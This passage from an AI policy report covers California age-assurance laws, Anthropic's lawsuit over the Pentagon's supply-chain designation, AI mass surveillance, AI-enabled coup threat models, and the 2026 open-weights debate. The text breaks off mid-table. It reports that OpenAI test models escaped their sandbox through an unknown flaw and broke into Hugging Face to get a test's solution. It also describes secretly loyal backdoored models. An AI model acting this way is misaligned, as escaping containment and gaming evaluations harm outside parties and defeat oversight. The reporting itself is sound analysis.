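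Identity documents are more accurate, though some adults have none and a teenager can borrow a parent's. Users also have to send them to someone, and EFF has long warned that such data could be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had attacked a contractor and might have obtained the ID photographs of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age.

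In a better design, a separate body checks the document once and issues a digital token confirming only that the holder is over 18. The chatbot company never learns the person's name, and with careful cryptography the issuer doesn't learn where the person uses the token. A well-built token system is therefore an exception to EFF's (2026) claim that every verification system makes people hand over sensitive data that links them to their online activity. But people would still have to trust the issuer, and those without documents would still be shut out.

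### The reply from parents' groups

Parents' groups point out that children are also harmed when companies don't know their users' ages. Shops check ages before selling alcohol, and customers accept it. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor who opposed the House bill as too weak, told a briefing that social media companies were asking to become an industry with "no duty to design their products with safety". On this view, a duty of care regulates the design of a product, much like a car maker's duty to design safe brakes, and not what anyone says. The comparison works for features such as endless scrolling, but it is harder to apply when the alleged defect is something the chatbot wrote.

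There is good evidence that many young people use these products. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72 per cent of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Neither figure shows how often a chatbot made things worse, since people who are already in distress may seek one out, and some may get useful help. The individual cases are stronger evidence about faults in particular products, because investigators can read what the chatbot wrote, but these cases can't show how common such outcomes are.

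That evidence supports crisis procedures and safer design more clearly than it supports a ban. Ambrose (2026) reaches a similar view in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and recommends transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards. Ambrose rejects age verification and blanket bans as ineffective ideas borrowed from social media policy.

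### AB 1043 and volunteer operating systems

California chose attestation in AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, which Newsom signed in October 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027. Common Sense Media supported it (*In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections*, 2025), and so did Google and Meta. The law is milder than those in Utah, Texas and Louisiana, which require app stores to verify ages and get a parent's approval before a minor downloads an app, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*.

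Suppose a mother sets up a tablet for her 14-year-old son. The operating system asks for his age or birth date and places him in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When he downloads and opens a chatbot app, the app requests and receives a signal that he is between 13 and 15, without his name or birthday. The law then treats the app's developer as knowing his age range, which could trigger duties under other laws, including SB 243's protections for known minors.

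Nobody checks a document, so the son could set up the tablet himself and claim to be 30. EFF nevertheless considers the law unconstitutional and expects penalties of up to $7,500 per affected child to push companies towards ID checks and face scans. The law makes that less likely than EFF suggests because, as CyberInsider explains, it protects companies that act in good faith when an age signal turns out to be wrong.

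Volunteer developers had a more immediate problem. Volunteers or small non-profits maintain many of the versions, called distributions, of the free operating system Linux. Slater explains that AB 1043 was written for a company like Apple or Microsoft, which has an account-setup process and can send signals to apps. A Linux distribution may have no central accounts. Its maintainers often don't know who has installed it, and anyone who dislikes an age prompt can delete it and share the modified version. The law also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code to a larger system. Open-source organisations warned that small projects might have to stop serving Californians.

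Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 1043, responded with AB 1856, a bill to amend it. Under the text in LegiScan's *California AB1856* (2026), someone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify the software" is not an operating system provider. The bill doesn't treat components as applications unless consumers get them as stand-alone applications. It also bars anyone from requesting an age signal unless a law requires it. Colorado put a similar exemption into its own age-attestation law, according to Slater.

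The version of AB 1856 that EFF criticised in May 2026 exempted open-source systems but would have required every browser and website to ask for users' ages. The legislature removed that requirement, and in July EFF dropped its opposition to the bill while continuing to oppose the law it amends. At the end of August the bill passed both chambers without a vote against it (Linuxiac's *California’s Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact*).

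LegiScan last lists the bill as enrolled on 27 August, the step before it goes to the governor, and Newsom's signature is unconfirmed. He had until the end of September to act. A California bill becomes law without a signature if the governor doesn't veto it in time, so the exemption will apply in January unless he vetoed it.

The exemption does little harm to child safety, since few children install Linux, and it spares volunteers a duty they couldn't carry out. The exemption is less clear for mixed products. CyberInsider gives the example of SteamOS, Valve's system for gaming devices, which combines open-source components with proprietary software. As a company, Valve could easily ask users for their birth dates.

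An exemption based only on the licence would be harder to justify in a frontier AI law, because a large company can publish a dangerous model under a free licence. But the episode shows that open-source developers can win a precise exemption from legislators who still support the law's aim.

### Whether the alliance cost AI safety groups support

Encode and EFF are now on opposite sides of the CHATBOT Act. Both criticised the KIDS Act, Encode because it did too little and EFF because it would lead to age checks. But no civil-liberties group is known to have opposed a frontier-AI bill because its sponsors had supported child-safety laws. EFF set out its objections to SB 1047 before most of the chatbot bills existed.

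In September 2025, Encode and its allies were asking California's senators to pass AB 1064 in the same week that the legislature was finishing SB 53. EFF and the ACLU still took neither side on SB 53. Encode's alliance with the supporters of AB 1064 may be part of the reason they didn't support SB 53, but they had been no closer to endorsing SB 1047, when child safety was not an issue.

Privacy groups have continued to work with both movements. In August 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, jointly urged senators to pass the Youth AI Privacy Act. They argued in their letter that children should not have to surrender intimate conversations "to improve a company’s commercial product" (EPIC, 2026). Privacy groups can more easily support limits on how companies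 use children's data than requirements to collect more of it.

The groups seem to treat frontier AI rules and age checks as separate issues, and AI safety groups have gained more from the alliance than they have visibly lost. That could change if Congress put both into one package, much as House leaders combined twelve bills into the KIDS Act. EFF could then no longer oppose the age checks while staying neutral on the frontier rules.

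## 2026: Anthropic's case against the Pentagon and shared opposition to state surveillance

In March 2026, EFF, FIRE, the ACLU and CDT went to court in support of Anthropic, an AI company that had endorsed SB 53. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The government had responded by declaring the company a "supply-chain risk" to national security.

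### The refusal and the designation

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

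That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right about the law, a promise to obey it would have done little to protect Americans from that surveillance.

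On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, threatening otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

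Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because the government had relied on two procurement laws and challenges to them go to different courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott, and the designation under a law on national security systems | Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
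| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government expected to fight the ruling | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

### Why the courts disagreed

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without that speech.

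Judge Lin found the motive in the government's own documents. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government's lawyers later abandoned that claim and did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it cannot reach a model running on Pentagon systems. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

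Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She read the procurement law as aimed at covert sabotage, not open disputes over a contract. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's boycott. Lin rejected one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

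The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, contrasting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He held that Hegseth had stayed within both the 2018 act and the Constitution. Judge Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

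At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a fair description of every large AI model, including Claude. In the California case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. If opacity and distrust are enough to justify exclusion, officials can exclude almost any AI company they have fallen out with.

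Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that it would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

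Together, the two rulings allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own supply chain but not to impose the government-wide ban or the boycott. That division may not last. The government appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) predicted that the government would contest her August ruling too.

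Lin did not decide whether the design of an AI model is protected speech, or whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint. Neither lawsuit included a request for a ruling on whether the surveillance Anthropic refused to assist would be legal.

### What the outside briefs argued

FIRE and EFF filed a joint brief with the First Amendment Lawyers Association, the Cato Institute (a libertarian think tank) and Chamber of Progress (the industry lobby that had opposed SB 1047). They made the retaliation argument that Lin accepted, and also argued that Anthropic's choices about how Claude responds, including its safeguards, are themselves expression. On this view, an order to remove a safeguard is like an order to change an editorial. FIRE (2026) and its partners describe Claude as "fundamentally expressive", and the Cato Institute compares Claude's answers to traditional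 media curated by human editors.

The second argument could cause trouble for AI safety groups. If a company's safeguards are editorial choices, a state that requires safeguards is also dictating editorial choices, and a company such as xAI could use the argument against safety laws that Anthropic supports. Lin's narrower reasoning avoids this problem because it protects a company that criticises the government without treating every decision about a model as speech.

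The expression argument also fits the facts less well than the retaliation argument. EFF described the dispute as an attempt to make a private company "rewrite its code". Claude's training does shape what it will refuse, but the two disputed limits were contract terms, and the Pentagon demanded different terms in the negotiations.

In a separate brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate among the people who best understand how AI could go catastrophically wrong. Their argument resembles the case for whistleblower protection, although the person who spoke out here was a chief executive with a large legal budget.

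The ACLU and CDT wrote mainly about surveillance. They wanted the judges to understand why Anthropic's warnings mattered to the public and therefore deserved First Amendment protection. Their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) says the brief covers how much data agencies collect, what AI tools can do with it, and why existing law is inadequate.

Four human-rights organisations, Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights, Tech Justice Law and the Abolitionist Law Center, supported neither side and objected that Anthropic's limits were too narrow. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), the military was already using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. The groups argued that AI which proposes targets within seconds leaves the officer approving a strike little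 time to check it, so a ban on *fully* autonomous weapons misses much of the danger. They cited an estimate of more than 1,200 civilian deaths in Iran. That figure covers the whole war and doesn't show what part Claude played, but the groups' argument about hurried approval doesn't depend on it.

The four groups also noted that a limit on surveillance "of Americans" does not cover non-citizens living in the United States. The ACLU and CDT cite a 2025 report that the State Department planned to use AI to find foreign students who appeared to support Hamas and revoke their visas.

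The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump, was the only outside group to support the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but said it should not become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious objection, because voters can't remove Amodei. It justifies ending the contract, a step Anthropic had offered to help with, but doesn't explain why companies that didn't use Claude for military work should have had to stop dealing with Anthropic.

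### What AI adds to surveillance

Government agencies can buy records of where people go from data brokers, who buy them from the developers of phone apps. Civil-liberties groups call this the data-broker loophole. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it did not think this ruling covered data it could buy. Federal law also restricts what phone and internet companies may hand to the government, but it doesn't stop a broker from selling similar information.

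Agencies also collect data themselves. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies, without a separate warrant for each target. When an American writes to one of those foreigners, the agency gets those messages too, and officials can later search the collection for the American's name.

For a long time, an agency could have data without being able to use it. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to combine one person's movements, purchases and posts into a profile. Profiling a million people would take four million hours, or a year's work for about 2,000 analysts. If software could do the same job for ten cents a person, the total would be $100,000. The agency would have no more data than before and might not have broken any law. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rule written when analysis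 was expensive may offer much less protection now.

For example, EFF says an agency might infer from such a profile that someone belongs to a particular mosque because they visited its website, followed its social media accounts and were nearby during services, though each fact means little alone. AI can also compare anonymous posts with public information to work out who wrote them. EFF adds that people who fear being watched tend to keep unpopular views to themselves, so surveillance does harm before anyone is arrested.

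Software that monitors everyone will wrongly flag many innocent people. Suppose 100 people in a population of a million are planning violence, and a program correctly flags 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would produce 99 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones. Officials could investigate each warning carefully, but that would require much of the labour the program was meant to save.

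### Reform of surveillance law

The limits in Anthropic's contract could not have solved these problems for the public, even if the Pentagon had accepted them. They would have applied only to Anthropic's product, and Anthropic couldn't check whether the Pentagon was following them. EFF complained that Congress's inaction had left protecting privacy largely to big technology companies, "something no one wants, including Big Tech".

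Alongside their brief, the ACLU and CDT promoted the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, named after the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The bill would forbid the government from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed a version by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In March 2026 the ACLU was still asking Congress to act.

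In April 2024, the House voted on whether officials should need a warrant to search messages collected under Section 702 for information about Americans. The proposal failed on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress then renewed the surveillance programme for only two years, so reformers were due to have another opportunity in April 2026.

The two reforms would close different gaps. The ban on purchases would stop an agency from buying the location records in the example above, but not from running AI on messages it had collected under Section 702. A warrant requirement for searches would protect those messages but not the purchased records. Even with both reforms, an agency could analyse public posts. A limit on AI surveillance itself, like the one in Anthropic's contract, would cover that too, though legislators would have to define how much monitoring counts as "mass" surveillance.

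### AI-enabled coups

Some AI safety researchers have come to a similar worry by studying coups. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) ask how a few people could use advanced AI to seize power in a country, including an established democracy. Anyone who wants to do so today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. AI that could do their jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary.

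The Forethought report describes three dangers:

1. **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could replace people who owe loyalty to the law with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
2. **Secret loyalties.** Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them covertly. If the military then adopted the model, it would be installing the plotter's agent in its own systems.
3. **Exclusive access.** A small group could have sole use of much better AI for planning, weapons development or hacking.

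Surveillance depends on human cooperation in the same way. The analysts in the example can object to an order, work slowly or tell a journalist. Much of what the public knows about American mass surveillance comes from Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor who leaked the agency's documents in 2013. Replacing the 2,000 analysts with software would save their wages, but it would also remove 2,000 potential witnesses. A government could then find and watch its opponents with only a few trusted people, which would make a coup easier to carry out and harder to reverse.

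In a long essay in January 2026, Amodei called for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in democracies. The Pentagon's lawyers included the essay in the official record of their decision.

The remedies overlap only in part.

| Remedy | Use against a coup | Fit with civil-liberties demands |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits on how the state uses AI, with outside oversight | Stops leaders from directing AI against the constitution | Close; these groups have long asked for courts and legislators to check surveillance |
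| Several AI suppliers for the government | No single company or official controls every system | Fairly close; both sides distrust concentrated power |
| Tests for secret loyalties | Finds models that covertly serve one person | Acceptable to many, but a compulsory test could face a free-speech challenge |
| Tight security for model weights | Makes theft and tampering harder | Conflicts with open release if it means keeping all powerful models private |
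| Monitoring users for signs of a plot | Might catch plotters early | Poor; the company would have to read private conversations |
| Warrants for buying or searching personal data | Makes it harder to track opponents | A central demand |

The disagreement over publishing model weights is the hardest to settle. Howard's warning about insiders with sole use of a private model applies here too. But a published model could also help a plotter, and whoever owns the most computing power would still get far more out of that model than anyone else. Which danger matters more probably depends on how far ahead of published models the best private ones are.

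The coup research also complicates the case for Anthropic, because Davidson and his colleagues include the heads of AI companies among the people who might seize power. A company that could switch off an army's AI whenever it disapproved would itself be a danger, much as AFPI says. Lin found that Anthropic could not do this, and a public contract dispute is very different from a coup. But for anyone worried about concentrated power, a law that binds both the Pentagon and its suppliers would be a better safeguard than relying on a chief executive's conscience.

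Civil-liberties groups can want such a law without accepting the Forethought scenario. A coup carried out mainly by machines would require AI that can replace soldiers and senior officials, but much less capable AI can sort location records and social media posts, and agencies already do some of this sorting.

### How far the alliance went

The agreement in the Anthropic case was real but limited. Digital-rights groups gave a safety-minded company substantial legal help within days of the lawsuits, but the organised AI safety movement was less visible. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for the D.C. Circuit lists outside briefs up to 22 April from former judges, retired officers, Catholic theologians, investors and technology trade associations, but none from the Center for AI Safety, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation or the Future of Life Institute. These four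 groups may have helped in other ways, or thought that a company with Anthropic's resources didn't need them. Still, as in the EU campaign for biometric bans, the digital-rights side did most of the visible work against surveillance.

The safety side has adopted some of the same language. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute coordinated a declaration on AI whose aims included avoiding concentrated power and preserving individual liberty. A declaration is easier to agree on than a bill because signatories don't have to decide who must get a warrant or whether a developer may publish its model weights.

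An alliance built around a company's lawsuit also depends on what the company does next. Michael and Amodei were still exchanging contract drafts on 4 March, and if they had settled that day, most of the briefs would not have been filed. The civil-liberties groups had their own reasons for filing, and the ACLU and CDT used the case to promote a law that would apply whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic was defending its business as well as its principles, and it expected the measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

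Even if Anthropic wins completely, the Pentagon could still use another company's model for the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the deal included safety protections, but Amodei called them "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

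## The open-weights letter of July 2026 and the evidence on released models

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a very large model, and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to the newer Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. By then the Trump administration had discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, and much of the American technology industry had signed a letter defending open weights.

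### Why Washington considered restrictions

American companies were turning to Chinese models because these were cheaper than the closed American ones and nearly as good. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials had looked in 2025 for ways to stop this. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their technology without a licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who wanted less regulation stopped these plans, but some of those officials had left by the time K3 appeared.

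In July, senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In public they complained mostly about distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Fable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that he also defended open models and ordinary distillation.

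Copying through distillation probably doesn't explain most of K3's strength. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that even Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation could explain it away. Officials also worried that American businesses would come to depend on Chinese software, and that criminals could misuse a powerful model that nobody could switch off. A ban on business use would reduce that dependence, but criminals would ignore it.

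### The letter and its signatories

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. It argues that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers who run their own copy keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories ask for computing power for start-ups and researchers and for investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and they oppose "premature restrictions on open models". They defend distillation as a common technique and would leave unlawful copying to narrower laws.

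The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The signatories reply that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. These arguments concern computer security or AI flaws in general. The letter doesn't mention biological weapons, where its argument is hardest to make.

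It began with 25 signatories:

| Main activity | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Chips, computers and business software | Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Dell Technologies, Palantir, CrowdStrike, Box, ServiceNow, Telnyx |
| AI models | Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs |
| AI products and testing | Perplexity, Replit, Arena |
| Open-source software and hosting | Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla |
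| Investment and start-up advocacy | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator, American Innovators Network |
| Minerals | Mariana Minerals |

Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft closed the list at more than 270. The final version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also lists Amazon, GitHub and EleutherAI. EFF and CDT are not on it, though people from both had signed Mozilla's statement on openness in 2023. This was an industry letter, and many of the companies stood to gain from what it asked for. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia, for example, benefits from every extra model that creates demand for its chips.

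### Anthropic's reply and Masnick's rebuttal

Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July Dario Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, a risk that does not depend on whether the weights are public. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights might make this worse because nobody can monitor or withdraw them, but he argued that banning American businesses from using the models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

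Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory pre-release safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He agreed with much of the letter, but not with its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

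The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That is compatible with Amodei's denial, because chip controls and a distillation crackdown would both hold back Chinese developers without banning open weights.

Two days later, in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused Amodei of opposing a ban while asking for measures that would make good open models much harder to build. Mike Masnick runs Techdirt, a blog that has long opposed restrictions on online speech and software. He argued that if safety tests catch dangerous models, a crackdown on distillation only protects Anthropic from cheaper competitors and doesn't improve safety. He compared distillation to reading, and noted that Anthropic had itself trained models on pirated books and paid a large settlement to their authors. He warned that compulsory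 tests could become a formality that only the largest companies could afford. He expected AI security to follow the pattern of open-source software, where public scrutiny has tended to get flaws fixed sooner.

Masnick is right that distillation has little to do with misuse, but Amodei had proposed the crackdown mainly to slow the Chinese state, and safety tests would not do that. Masnick's warning about the cost of testing is stronger. An exemption for weak models would spare most volunteers that cost, but not a small company whose open model came close to the frontier. The comparison with software is less convincing, because a browser's maker can send every user a fix, but a developer can't update weights that people have already downloaded.

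### What Washington did next

The administration backed away from the harshest options after industry protests and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder. In August it drew up a voluntary framework for cooperating with developers before they release powerful models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release, though separate talks about limiting Chinese models continued.

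On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise, and gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. DoorDash had signed the July letter. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead.

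The chairs' proposal is much narrower than a general ban and has a different aim from frontier safety laws. A bank that runs a Chinese model on its own servers doesn't have to send data to China, but it may be unable to tell whether the weights contain hidden behaviour. Keeping the model out of a power station reduces that danger, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading the model to write malware.

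China might also limit the supply. Uren predicted in July that Beijing would soon find it too risky to let companies publish ever more powerful models. But according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the export controls China proposed in October would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

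### The Hugging Face incident

While Washington was debating Chinese open models, closed American models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model to test how well they could exploit software flaws. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the solution to the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

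Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew who was responsible for the intrusion. According to the disclosure, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's servers, and the attacker then stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

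Leading closed models refused to analyse the attacker's activity because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The model processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days, and no stolen credentials were sent outside the company.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Nvidia used the episode to argue that defenders need models they can run themselves. OpenAI stressed that models with such skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Uren argued that the open model had filled a real gap, but that the attack also showed what open models might soon do once someone removed their safeguards.

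The case supports the letter's claim that closed models are not inherently safe, since a company's own testing caused the harm. It doesn't show that publishing such models would be safer. OpenAI had to weaken the safeguards itself, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can do so. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Marginal risk, step by step

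Many arguments about open weights turn on marginal risk, and the best-known method for assessing it comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues' *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The authors included staff of EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative. Their framework has six steps, applied here to a criminal who wants to use Kimi K3 to take over a small company's network:

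1. **Identify the threat.** Specify who the attacker is and what they would do. In this case, the criminal has little training but has already got into one computer.
2. **Estimate the existing risk without open models.** The criminal could buy hacking tools, hire someone, or try to trick a closed model into helping.
3. **List the existing defences.** The company may have security software and up-to-date systems, and the provider of a closed model can close the criminal's account.
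4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Test what K3 contributes beyond those alternatives.
5. **Ask how easily society can defend against the added risk.** The company might use AI to find its own weaknesses first.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** For example, a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one.

Government testers have supplied some of the evidence for the fourth step. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps with their safeguards switched off. K3's own safeguards did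 not stop it from attacking. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so the result suggests a danger to weakly protected companies but is much weaker evidence about well-protected ones.

In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that most research on misuse had skipped some of the steps needed to establish the marginal risk of open models. The criticism was fair, but the lack of evidence about the models of 2024 doesn't show that the models of 2026 are safe.

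The result also depends on the baseline. The framework compares an open model with a world without open models, but developers often use a more lenient baseline. Thinking Machines, an American company, asked whether its two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. By that standard, K3 should be compared with GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps on the same network. The next developer can then compare its model with K3, so the total risk can keep rising while each release looks acceptable, as Bengio and colleagues warned.

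Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) questions whether testing and training a model are enough to make it safe. Whether an answer does harm depends on who asked for it and what they do next, and the model usually lacks that information. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences outside the model, such as in email filters and software updates, and use model tests mainly as early warning of what attackers will be able to do.

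Hugging Face's experience fits this argument well, because the closed models could not distinguish its investigators from criminals. But a company that hosts a model can learn some of the missing context by verifying that a customer is a security firm, or by noticing that one account is attacking hundreds of networks. A developer that has published its weights can do neither. Defences outside the model also need to exist already, and there may be none against a new pathogen.

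### How many months open models trail

The defenders' head start depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Researchers measure the lag by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates of the lag in general ability and in hacking. UK AISI ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, used scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

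| Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
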